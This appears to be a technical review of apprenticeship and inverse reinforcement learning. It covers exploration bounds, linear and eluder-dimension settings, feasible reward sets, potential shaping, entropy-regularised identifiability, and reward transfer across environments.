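Abbeel and Ng (2005) had reached the opposite conclusion in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*. They were working on an autonomous helicopter, which could crash while exploring unfamiliar states. Their first crash happened when a human pilot, exploring the limits of flight by hand, moved the controls so violently that the rotor head broke apart.

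In their setting, the reward is known and only the transitions are unknown. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Record a teacher's demonstrations and estimate the teacher's total reward.
2. Fit a transition model to all the data so far and plan the best policy for that model.
3. Try the policy on the real system. Stop if it does about as well as the teacher. Otherwise, add the new data and return to step 2.

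The algorithm never tries an action just to learn about it. The proof shows that enough demonstrations make the model accurate for the teacher's policy, and that it stays accurate for that policy as more data are added. The planner could choose the teacher's policy, so the policy it does choose performs at least as well in the model. If that policy does clearly worse than the teacher's in reality, it must have visited states and actions where the model is inaccurate, and those visits supply the missing data. This can happen only a limited number of times before the model is accurate for all the states and actions that matter.

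Abbeel and Ng note that even a bad teacher's demonstrations are enough if they visit the good parts of the state space.

The theorem requires on the order of S³AH⁵/ε³ demonstrations for a total shortfall of ε. With its constants included, the 32-step chain would need about a trillion demonstrations to guarantee a shortfall of at most 3.2 out of 32. Fewer may be enough, but the size of this bound shows how much the proof relies on plentiful data. Shani and colleagues add that the algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε⁵ trials in the environment, compared with 1/ε² episodes for OAL.

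The two results are compatible, because abundant demonstrations show the learner the transitions along the expert's path, which it would otherwise have to discover by exploring. Abbeel and Ng's stopping test also needs the true reward, which an apprentice doesn't have.

Regret also doesn't measure how dangerous individual episodes are. With the constants in OAL's proof and δ = 0.05, the bonus in the chain exceeds 32, the largest possible total cost, until the learner has tried an action more than 170 times at that step. Until then, the learner treats the action as if it had no cost, which is harmless in a simulated chain but unacceptable for a helicopter.

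### Replacing states with features

Abbeel and Ng also covered continuous systems in which the next state is a linear function of features of the current state and of the controls, plus noise. The requirements for these systems grow polynomially with the number of dimensions instead of the number of states. Researchers later found other kinds of structure with a similar effect.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting*, assume that the transitions follow a linear mixture model:

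p_h(s′ | s, a) = θ_h · φ(s, a, s′)

The learner knows the k features in φ but not the weights θ_h. For example, a warehouse robot might have one simulator for dry floors and another for wet floors, while the real floor behaves like a mixture of the two. The learner then estimates only two weights at each step, no matter how many positions the robot can occupy.

The algorithm alternates policy and reward updates, as OAL does. It estimates θ_h by regression and gives a bonus to actions whose outcomes are still uncertain. It needs on the order of H⁴k³/ε² episodes when rewards can be as large as √k per step. Rescaling the rewards to at most 1 divides the regret by √k, which reduces the requirement to the order of H⁴k²/ε² episodes.

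Every table of transitions is also a linear mixture, with one feature for each of the S²A combinations of state, action and next state. Setting k = S²A in the rescaled bound gives H⁴S⁴A²/ε², which is S²A times OAL's H⁴S²A/ε². A general method can therefore have a much weaker guarantee on tabular problems than a method designed for them.

Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher (2024), in *Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDP without exploration assumptions*, study linear MDPs, in which the same k features determine both the costs and the transitions:

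c_h(s, a) = w_h · φ(s, a)

p_h(s′ | s, a) = μ_h(s′) · φ(s, a)

The unknown μ_h contains k numbers for every state, which seems to bring S back. But the learner only needs to predict future costs. If V(s′) is the expected cost from s′ onwards, then

Σ_{s′} p_h(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) = φ(s, a) · v, where v = Σ_{s′} μ_h(s′) · V(s′)

Regression can estimate the vector v, which has only k entries, without estimating μ_h. The bonus depends on how well earlier visits cover the direction of φ(s, a). With one indicator feature per state–action pair, the bonus is proportional to 1/√(n + 1), which is almost the same as OAL's bonus.

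A linear MDP is a much stronger assumption than a linear cost. In a linear MDP, two state–action pairs with the same features must have the same cost and the same probability of leading to each next state. If each door in the five-room example has the features of the room behind it, doors D and E have the same features but lead to different rooms, so those two features can't describe the transitions. Five doors with five different destinations need at least five features. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 grid needed only 64 features for its cost, but a linear MDP would need about as many features as the grid has cells (16,384).

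### Small cost steps and greedy policies

PPIL, an earlier method for linear MDPs, assumes persistent excitation, which means that every policy the learner tries must cover all directions of the feature space. With tabular features, a deterministic policy violates this assumption because it takes only one action in each state.

Viano and colleagues removed the assumption. BRIG, their algorithm for fixed-length episodes, first changes the cost by a small step and then plans a greedy policy for the new cost. The order matters because a greedy learner can do badly in every episode if the cost can change after it commits to a policy. As in MWAL, the cost changes slowly, so large policy changes don't cause endless cycling.

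BRIG needs on the order of H⁴k³/ε² episodes and H²k/ε² demonstrations. Viano and colleagues also analysed ILARL, which updates both the policy and the cost in small steps and would need H⁶k³·log A/ε⁴ episodes in the same setting. Small policy steps produce policies that choose actions at random, and the usual way of analysing old data for such policies brings S and A back into the bound. ILARL avoids this by collecting fresh data for each policy, which requires more episodes.

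In experiments on a continuous grid world, the expert acted at random half the time. With one or two demonstrations, ILARL matched the expert and needed fewer episodes than PPIL, GAIL and three other methods.

BRIG's bound is smaller than OAL's when k³ is less than S²A. For 16,384 states and four actions, that means fewer than 1,024 features.

### The eluder dimension

For classes that are neither tables nor linear functions, theorists often use the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013. A state–action pair counts as new if two functions in the class can nearly agree on every pair the learner has already visited but differ clearly on this one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every pair is new relative to those before it. Roughly, it is the number of times a function that fits all the past data can still be clearly wrong.

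The eluder dimension is 5 for a table of values for the five rooms, since knowing four values doesn't determine the fifth. It is 2 for weighted sums of the two features, since the values in rooms B and C determine all the others. In general, it is S·A for a table and about k for linear functions, up to logarithmic factors.

A small class can have a large eluder dimension. Suppose exactly one of 16,384 cells contains a trapdoor. There are 16,384 possible environments, and the natural logarithm of that number is only 9.7. But each safe step rules out only one environment, so the learner may have to test almost every cell, and the eluder dimension is 16,383. The logarithm of a cost class's size determines how many demonstrations are enough, but it is a poor guide to how much exploration a learner needs.

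Neural networks can also have a very large eluder dimension. For example, consider a class of networks with p inputs, each equal to −1 or 1, and one hidden unit that computes ReLU(w · x − p + 1), where every weight is also −1 or 1. The output is 1 when x equals w and 0 otherwise, so a single unit can pick out any one of the 2^p inputs. With 17 inputs, the eluder dimension of this class is about 131,000. Bounds based on the eluder dimension are therefore most useful for classes that are close to linear, and they can't guarantee efficient exploration for neural networks in general.

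These bounds depend on the complexity of the functions that predict transitions or future costs, as well as on the cost class. OPT-AIL, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns action values directly. Its bound contains a variant of the eluder dimension and the logarithms of two covering numbers, one for the costs and one for the action values. A richer cost class can indirectly increase the exploration needed, because the action-value class must then represent long-term costs under more cost functions.

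*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) learns the transitions separately from the reward. Its algorithm, MB-AIL, keeps every transition model that explains the data almost as well as the best one. It then chooses the pair of policy and model with the highest predicted reward, which encourages exploration without a separate bonus. The leading term of its bound on environment interactions doesn't contain the size of the reward class.

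That term is also proportional to σ², the variance of the total reward, which makes the bound "second-order". If the environment and the policies are nearly deterministic, σ² is small and the learner needs fewer episodes.

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of episodes. The bound contains the factor exp(−N), where N is the number of demonstrations, and this factor is already about 0.00005 when N is ten. The result therefore shows that a learner must interact with the environment when demonstrations are very scarce, but it doesn't establish how much interaction is needed when they are plentiful.

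### Episodes needed in each setting

In this table, ε is the permitted total shortfall per episode, M is a covering number or the number of candidate functions, and dim is the eluder dimension or a variant of it. The bounds omit constants, logarithms of the other quantities and smaller terms.

| Setting | Assumption on cost | Assumption on dynamics | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical linear (Syed and Schapire) | Linear in k features | Known or simulated | None |
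| Tabular (Shani and colleagues) | Any table with entries from 0 to 1 | Any transitions among S states | H⁴S²A/ε² |
| Linear mixture (Liu and colleagues) | Linear in k features, up to √k per step | k unknown mixture weights per step | H⁴k³/ε² |
| Linear MDP (Viano and colleagues) | Linear in k features | Linear in the same features | H⁴k³/ε² |
| General, value-based (OPT-AIL) | Any class with a limited covering number | Action values with limited dim | H⁴·dim·log(M_cost·M_value)/ε² |
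| General, model-based (Li and colleagues) | Any class that contains the true reward | A class of models with limited dim, the same at every step | σ²·dim·log(M_model)/ε² |

The variance σ² is at most of order H², so the last row grows more slowly with H than the others. Part of the difference arises because the last row applies only when the transitions are the same at every step, while OAL and BRIG allow them to change.

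All the non-zero entries are upper bounds, and some may be far from the best possible. Li and colleagues cite a lower bound for discounted linear MDPs that grows in proportion to k rather than k³. Zhou and colleagues' bound is only of order 1/ε episodes, but it applies to their penalised objective.

### Exploration with neural networks

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, tested exploration bonuses on six Atari games. Their method, ILDE, combines an imitation reward with one reward for states unlike those in the learner's recent experience and another for transitions that a model trained on the demonstrations predicts badly. The theoretical version needs on the order of H⁸·dim·log M/ε³ episodes, where M is the covering number of the action-value class. The theorem does not cover the practical version, which uses neural networks.

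Each learner received 10% of a recording that ended when the expert first lost a life. ILDE's average score was 5.33 times the expert's, compared with 3.50 times without the first bonus. The bonus raised the average score in five of the six games. In StarGunner, the score was 25,361 with the bonus and 478 without it, although results with the bonus varied greatly between runs.

Even without any imitation reward, ILDE scored 4.71 times as much as the expert, while a learner with only an imitation reward scored 0.37 times as much. Most of the gain therefore came from seeking novelty, which often raises the score in these games. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on this. The experiment shows that exploration can improve a game score when demonstrations are scarce, but it is weak evidence that exploration helps a learner imitate its expert.

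## Can the expert's cost be recovered and reused elsewhere?

An apprentice that behaves like the expert does as well as the expert under any cost, so it doesn't need to recover the true one. The true cost matters when the environment changes, because a copied policy may then fail, and when someone wants to know what the expert was trying to achieve.

Even a learner that knows the expert's whole policy can only narrow the true cost down to the feasible set, which contains every cost in the class under which that policy is optimal.

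### When is the expert's policy optimal?

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. The condition is simplest when costs depend only on the state and episodes are endless, with discount factor γ. Let V^E(s) be the expert's expected discounted cost from state s onwards, and a^E its action in s. The expert is optimal if no other action leads to a cheaper future:

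Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a^E) · V^E(s′) ≤ Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) · V^E(s′), for every state s and action a

The cost of s itself drops out because the agent incurs it whichever action it takes. Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derive the condition this way from Bellman's rule that an optimal action minimises present plus future cost.

The future costs also depend on c. Let P^E be the table of transition probabilities between states under the expert, and P_a the table for an agent that always takes action a. Then V^E = c + γP^E V^E, so V^E = (I − γP^E)⁻¹c, where I is the identity matrix. The condition becomes

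(P_a − P^E)(I − γP^E)⁻¹ c ≥ 0, for every action a

For rewards, the inequality points the other way.

The condition that the expert is optimal is a set of linear inequalities in the cost c. A cost of zero everywhere satisfies them, and so does the sum of any two solutions. For example, if the expert always enters room A, the condition only requires that no other room has a lower cost than A. With five rooms, a table of random costs meets it one time in five.

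Ng and Russell suggest using a linear program to find the reward that separates the expert's policy most clearly from worse ones. In this example, that means a cost of 0 for room A and 1 for every other room. This choice is a convention, because the expert's behaviour shows that room E is no better than room A, but not that it is as bad as possible.

### Changes to the cost that never affect the optimal policy

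Adding a constant to every cost doesn't change which policy is best. Neither does multiplying every cost by a positive number, since that multiplies every policy's total cost by the same number.

Potential shaping is a less obvious change. Choose any number z_h(s), called a potential, for each state and step, with z_{H+1} = 0 after the last step. Then replace the cost by

c′_h(s, a) = c_h(s, a) + Σ_{s′} p_h(s′ | s, a) · z_{h+1}(s′) − z_h(s)

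On average, each step adds the next state's potential and subtracts the current state's. Over an episode, these terms all cancel except −z_1(s_1), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's expected total cost therefore changes by the same amount.

In the five rooms, suppose the true cost is 1 in rooms B and C and 0 elsewhere. A potential of 1 in those two rooms and 0 elsewhere moves the cost to the doors. Opening door B or C now has cost 1, and being in any room has cost 0. Every policy has the same total cost as before.

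Potential shaping makes the tabular feasible set large. A cost of ½ in every entry makes every policy optimal, and adding small shaping terms preserves this while keeping all entries between 0 and 1. Since the designer can choose H·S potentials freely, the feasible set has at least H·S dimensions, out of H·S·A in the whole class. With four actions, at least a quarter of the dimensions stay undetermined however many demonstrations the learner sees.

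### How linearity can shrink the feasible set to zero

Suppose again that the expert alternates between rooms A and D, and that only the rooms have costs. The feasible sets of the three classes are very different:

| Cost class | Costs that make the expert optimal |
|---|---|
| Bounded tabular | A and D cost the same, and B, C and E cost at least as much |
| Neural network | A, D and E cost the same, and B and C cost at least as much |
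| Linear | Only w = (0, 0) |

As in the discussion of true costs outside the class, rooms A and D cost the same under a linear cost only if w₁ + w₂ = 0. Rooms B and C cost w₁ and w₂, so one of them is then cheaper than A and D unless both weights are zero.

*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) gives the general rule. At each step, the features of the actions the expert takes form one group, and the features of the actions it does not take in the same states form another. If no hyperplane separates the two groups at any step, the feasible set contains only the zero reward. In the five rooms, the only line through the expert's two points is the diagonal of the square, and rooms B and C lie on opposite sides of it.

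The rule follows by working backwards from the end of the episode. The last step has no future cost, so the expert's actions there must have the lowest immediate cost, w · φ. If no hyperplane separates the groups, only w = 0 meets this condition. The second-to-last step then has no future cost either, so the same argument applies. Lazzati and colleagues note that the result needs only linear rewards, so the transitions can take any form.

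Even if the expert isn't indifferent, the feasible set can contain only zero because the class is too narrow, as it is here, or because the expert made a mistake. Even a rare mistake can have this effect, since the feasible set depends on which actions the expert takes, regardless of how often it takes them. Suppose the expert means to enter room A every time. If it does, any weights with w₁ ≤ 0 and w₂ ≤ 0 explain its behavior, which is a quarter of the plane. If its policy includes even a tiny chance of entering room B, w₂ must be zero and only a half-line remains. Adding a tiny chance of entering room D leaves only w = 0.

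### Why estimating the feasible set takes so many samples

Because of this sensitivity, estimating the feasible set takes many expert samples. Lazzati and colleagues prove that the number of samples must grow in proportion to the number of states S, even in a linear MDP and even if the learner can query the expert's action in any state.

*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) proves that a learner may have to ask about every state to find the feasible set, even when the cost is linear in a single feature. Take a task with one step, S possible starting states and two actions. The feature is 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, so the cost function has one unknown weight, w. If the expert takes action 1 in every state, any w ≤ 0 explains its behavior. If it takes action 2 in just one state, only w = 0 does. A learner that has seen the expert take action 1 in all the states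 but one can't tell which of these feasible sets is correct.

A linear MDP restricts the costs and the transitions but not the expert's policy. With 16,384 states, the learner needs 16,384 answers to determine which values one number can take. If the learner already knows the expert's policy, about H⁵k²/ε² episodes of exploration are enough, whatever the number of states, S.

### Scoring costs by how well they fit the expert

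Lazzati and colleagues' remedy is to score each cost instead of sorting costs into feasible and infeasible. The score is the amount by which the expert falls short of the best policy under that cost:

score(c) = ⟨c, d^E⟩ − min_π ⟨c, d^π⟩

A feasible cost scores zero, and a higher score means a worse fit. In the example with one exceptional state, if every starting state is equally likely, a weight of w = −1 scores 0 for the expert with no exception and 1/16,384 for the expert with one. The two scores are almost the same even though the experts' feasible sets differ sharply.

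The 2024 paper illustrates the score with a diner who chooses between a muffin, a cake and a soup. The true rewards are 1, 0.99 and −1, so the diner always picks the muffin.

| Candidate reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake slightly better than muffin | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Only soup is good | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Soup slightly better than muffin, cake bad | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |

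The feasible set excludes all three candidates. The score separates the first from the second but not from the third, although the third is badly wrong about both cake and soup. The diner never chose cake or soup, so the demonstrations contain no information about how the two compare. Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has the same limits on identification as the feasible set.

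The CATY-IRL algorithm first explores the environment without a reward. To score a candidate reward, it estimates the expert's total reward from the demonstrations and subtracts it from the best achievable total, which it estimates from the exploration data. It accepts the candidate if the score is below a chosen threshold. If ε is the error in the estimated score and the threshold is set to ε, the algorithm accepts every feasible reward with high probability, and any other reward it accepts has a true score of at most 2ε.

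The following numbers of trajectories are enough to score every reward in the class to within ε, up to constants and logarithms:

| Setting | Expert trajectories | Exploration episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular | H³SA/ε² | H³S²A/ε² |
| Linear rewards, any transitions | H³k/ε² | H³S²A/ε² |
| Linear MDP | H³k/ε² | H⁵k²/ε² |

For linear rewards, the first column does not include S because the expert's total reward depends only on its k feature expectations. Lazzati and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can explore substantially less in the tabular case. If the designer wants to check only a few rewards, the tabular exploration bound has one fewer factor of S. The 2024 work includes no experiments.

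The 2025 extension covers suboptimal experts, provided the designer knows a range for their shortfall. The exploration bounds stay the same. The extension also covers learners that can't explore and have only a fixed set of recorded data. The best achievable total may then depend on parts of the environment that the data don't cover, so the paper defines more robust scores. It gives an offline algorithm for tabular environments but not yet for linear MDPs.

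### Experts that value randomness

An optimal expert shows only which actions are best. An expert that sometimes takes worse actions, and takes them less often the worse they are, gives more information. Entropy-regularised models assume that the expert minimises its cost minus a bonus for randomness, with a weight λ called the temperature. Its policy is then

π^E_h(a | s) ∝ exp(−Q_h(s, a)/λ)

where Q is the expected cost from that step onwards, including the bonus. Suppose the expert enters rooms A and D with probability 0.4 each and the other three with probability 1/15 each. It enters room A six times as often as room E, so room E costs λ · log 6 ≈ 1.8λ more. An expert that never entered room E would show only that E is no better than A.

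Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved how far this kind of recovery can go. In the report's notation, the costs that explain the expert are exactly

c_h(s, a) = −λ · log π^E_h(a | s) + Σ_{s′} p_h(s′ | s, a) · z_{h+1}(s′) − z_h(s)

for any potentials z. The inequalities have turned into equations, and only potential shaping remains undetermined. A known temperature also fixes the scale.

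Setting all the potentials to zero gives the cost −λ · log π^E, which behaviour cloning can estimate without any inverse reinforcement learning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that this cost is enough to compare any two policies in the same environment. Recovering the exact cost matters when the transitions or the discount factor change, or when someone wants to interpret the cost.

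To select a single cost, the designer has to add information. For example, the designer might know the cost of one action, such as doing nothing, in every state, or the average cost over the actions. The 2025 method then needs only a cloned policy and a standard estimate of action values. But if this information is wrong, the recovered cost is wrong too.

The randomness assumption is also hard to test, because the model can perfectly fit any policy that gives every action some probability. If a driver can only brake or drive on, and brakes by accident 1% of the time, then in the model those accidents are choices that cost about 4.6λ more than driving on, where λ is the assumed temperature. Doubling λ doubles every such difference.

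In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) choose one of the shaped versions. They clone the expert, take the logarithm of the cloned policy, and add the shaping terms that minimize the reward's average square over the expert's visits. This gives one well-defined reward, but not necessarily the expert's true one.

The analysis assumes a known temperature and discount factor, a finite set of actions, and demonstrations that form a fast-mixing Markov chain. Every candidate policy must also give each action at least a fixed minimum probability. If the policy class has a limited covering number and contains the expert's policy, the squared error of the reward falls as 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of recorded steps.

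The squared error falls much more slowly if the designer knows only that the action values are smooth functions of the state. With p state measurements and smoothness β, it falls as n^(−2β/(2β+p)), again up to logarithmic factors, and a lower bound has the same dependence on n. For 17 measurements and β = 1, halving the squared error takes about 700 times as much data.

### Choosing the simplest cost

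Another way to choose within the feasible set is to prefer simple costs. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) consider rewards that change during an episode, as when an animal explores, becomes thirsty and later heads home. They assume an entropy-regularised expert and known transitions, and study two kinds of simplicity.

One method looks for the reward that switches the fewest times. Working backward from the last step, it keeps the reward constant for as long as the expert's policy allows, then starts a new interval. Shehab and colleagues prove that this greedy procedure minimizes the number of switches. Their other method assumes that a few unknown features generate the rewards at all steps, and searches for the features and their weights together using a convex approximation.

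They tested the switching method on a 5 by 5 grid with 50 steps and five switches. With the expert's exact policy it found all five. With sampled demonstrations, it needed millions:

| Trajectories | Switches found, on average | Agreement with the true intervals (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 2,000,000 | 4.1 | 0.88 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |

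With less data, the method finds too few switches rather than too many. But eight million trajectories for a 25-cell grid is far more than anyone could collect from a human expert.

### Why a recovered cost can fail in a new environment

Shaping terms cancel only under the transition probabilities used to calculate them. For example, suppose the learned cost is 1 for opening door B or C and 0 for being in any room. If builders swap the rooms behind doors A and B, an agent that minimises this cost can still alternate between doors A and D. Half the time it now enters room B, where the true cost is 1, so the learned cost works no better here than copying the expert's old policy.

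Belomestny and colleagues' least-squares rule doesn't solve this problem. Without discounting, it splits each cost difference between rooms equally between the door and the room. After the swap, low-cost door A leads to the high-cost room, and high-cost door B leads to the low-cost room. The total costs are equal, so the agent can't tell which door is better.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in earlier work that exact transfer to every nearby environment requires recovering the reward up to a constant. Their 2024 paper, *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes two ways to do this. One is to restrict the reward class, for example to rewards that depend only on the state. The other is to learn from several experts who share a reward but act in different environments. A reward learned from only one expert can still transfer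 approximately if the new transitions are similar enough to those in the expert's environment.

### Costs that depend only on the state

A state-only cost can't penalize the choice of door, because the agent is in the start cell whichever door it opens. It has to assign costs to the rooms instead, and those costs stay correct when the builders rearrange the doors.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) uses this idea with neural networks. As *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out, AIRL builds its discriminator from a function with two parts:

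f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γ · h(s′) − h(s)

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / [exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a | s)]

Here D estimates the probability that a transition came from the expert, the reverse of GAIL's convention. The network h absorbs the shaping terms, so the designer can discard h after training and keep g as the reward. If transitions are deterministic and both the true reward and g depend only on the state, g should equal the true reward up to a constant.

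Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested transfer on two tasks. In the first, a point agent had to reach a goal in a small maze whose wall moved between training and testing. They trained AIRL and GAN-GCL, an adversarial version of guided cost learning, with both state-only and state–action rewards. Only AIRL with state-only rewards reached the goal consistently. Direct policy transfer and the state–action rewards led the agent along its old path, which the wall now blocked.

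In the second task, a simulated four-legged ant learned to walk and then had to move with two legs disabled. Fu and colleagues say on their project page that the two front legs were also shortened. State-only AIRL scored 130.3 on the disabled ant, which learned a new way of moving from the recovered reward.

The comparison with GAN-GCL is less informative, because Fu and colleagues say that GAN-GCL already performed poorly on the original task. *f-IRL* (2020) repeated the ant test with 16 expert trajectories and the AIRL team's environment code, but could not reproduce AIRL's published performance, so it used the published score for comparison. Its own method, which matches the states that the expert visits, did transfer, and the disabled ant dragged itself forward using the broken legs as supports.

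State-only costs don't remove every ambiguity. Suppose an optimal expert always enters room A, and that room is later closed. The demonstrations don't show whether room B or room C is the better second choice. The linear costs with weights (−1, −0.1) and (−0.1, −1) both explain the expert's behavior, but the first sends the agent to room B and the second sends it to room C.

Restricting the cost to depend only on the state can also exclude the true cost. For example, a running robot's true cost may include motor effort, which depends on the action. A state-only cost can't include that effort unless the state records it.

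### Learning from several environments

Demonstrations from a second environment can show how much of the cost belongs to the doors and how much to the rooms. Suppose an entropy-regularised expert demonstrates in the original building, and again after builders change the doors so that door A leads to room B, door B to room C, and so on, with the last door leading to room A. The differences between the two sets of demonstrations determine all the rooms' relative costs. If the builders swap only the rooms behind doors A and B, the second set determines the difference between those two rooms but gives no new information about how costs divide between door and room for C, D and E.

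Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact condition for two environments. A cost remains ambiguous only if its change counts as potential shaping in both. Let E be the matrix that copies each state's potential to all of its actions, and let P¹ and P² be the two transition matrices. The cost is then identifiable up to a constant when

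rank[E − γP¹, E − γP²] = 2S − 1

Each environment contributes S shaping directions, and the constant direction is the only one that all environments must share. The paper also extends the condition to linear costs.

This test is too lenient for real data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show this with an example that has two states, one good and one bad. In the first environment, actions have no effect on where the agent goes, and in the second, one action has a tiny effect. The rank condition holds, but a reward that swaps good and bad explains both experts almost perfectly, because neither has much influence on its state. In a third environment where actions matter, an agent that optimizes the swapped reward moves away from the good state. The reward in this example depends only on the state, so restricting the class to state-only rewards does not prevent the failure.

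They therefore measure how different two environments are by the angle θ between their sets of shaping directions, leaving out the shared constant. If the recovered reward explains both experts to within ε̂, its error in any new environment is at most proportional to

ε̂ / sin²(θ/2)

This bound is about 66 times larger at an angle of 10 degrees than at 90 degrees. With the usual entropy bonus, the bound's constant can grow exponentially with the horizon. Transfer also becomes harder as the expert becomes more deterministic.

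Experiments on a windy grid matched the theory. One expert demonstrated in a north wind and the other in an east wind. The learned reward was then tested in environments with a south wind or rearranged actions. A stronger wind made the two training environments more different, and the reward then transferred better.

### Later tests of transfer

Shehab and colleagues learned rewards in an open grid and tested them in two altered ones. The first had barriers, and the second had sticky cells that held the agent in place with probability 0.8. They measured how well each resulting policy predicted the behaviour of an agent that followed the true reward. Higher log-likelihoods are better:

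| Policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Optimal for their few-feature reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Old policy from the open grid, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Maximum-entropy method, constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Dynamic method, randomly drifting weights | −1.355 | −1.278 |

In the grid with barriers, both competing rewards led to worse results than keeping the old policy. Both depended only on the state, so restricting rewards in this way did not ensure good transfer. The test favoured Shehab and colleagues' method because a few features generated the true reward and every method learned from the expert's exact policy.

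In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses the environments in which the expert demonstrates. The method assumes linear rewards and an entropy-regularised expert with a known temperature. The learner first cycles through the available environments, then repeatedly picks the one that would reveal most about the weights that are still uncertain.

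In the main test, the learner had ten randomly generated environments, each with 20 states and five actions. Each method's score was its worst shortfall on 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations, multiplied by 100. In one version of the test, the training environments all differed from one another by about the same amount, and in the other, some pairs differed more than others.

| Method | Even differences | Uneven differences |
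|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Cycling first, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

A reward learned in a single environment transferred worse than a cloned policy. Better transfer is the usual argument for learning a reward instead of a policy, but the reward transferred better only when the demonstrations came from several environments. Actively choosing the environments made a large difference when some were more informative than others, but little otherwise.

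In a second test with 100 random mazes, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling did with 100. It often chose unsolvable mazes, where walls block every goal. The expert then wanders at random, which shows that all the cells it can reach have the same reward.

Villin and colleagues prove that, after the first phase, the error across the available environments falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. In other environments, a further error can remain from parts of the reward that no available environment reveals, and more demonstrations don't reduce this error.

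### New states and new dynamics in the three classes

If the builders add a sixth room, a tabular cost has no entry for it, so the designer would have to guess one. If the transitions change but the states stay the same, the table still applies, but its entries may contain undetected shaping terms. The failures with a single environment in Villin and colleagues' test are close to this case, because their features were simple indicators of states and actions.

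Linear costs assign a value to any new state whose features the designer can measure. With weights (−½, −½), a sixth room with features (1, 1) costs −1, the same as room A. A room with features (1, 2) would cost −1.5, which is lower than any room the expert entered, although no demonstration supports that. A linear class also allows less shaping, since a shaping term must itself be a weighted sum of the features. If the features describe only the rooms, a linear cost can't assign a cost to the doors. The fast rate proved in 2026 for recovering linear weights still requires every change in the weights to affect the expert's behaviour, and in a single environment some changes may have no effect.

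Neural-network costs also assign a value to every new state, but for unfamiliar features that value depends on the architecture and the training. A flexible network that takes actions as inputs can absorb shaping almost as easily as a table, which is a problem when the dynamics change. AIRL's separate shaping network and state-only reward address this, and the maze result is good evidence that they can work. Villin and colleagues leave networks to future work, but suggest treating a network's last hidden layer as the features, so that their method could choose environments by the uncertainty in the final layer's weights.
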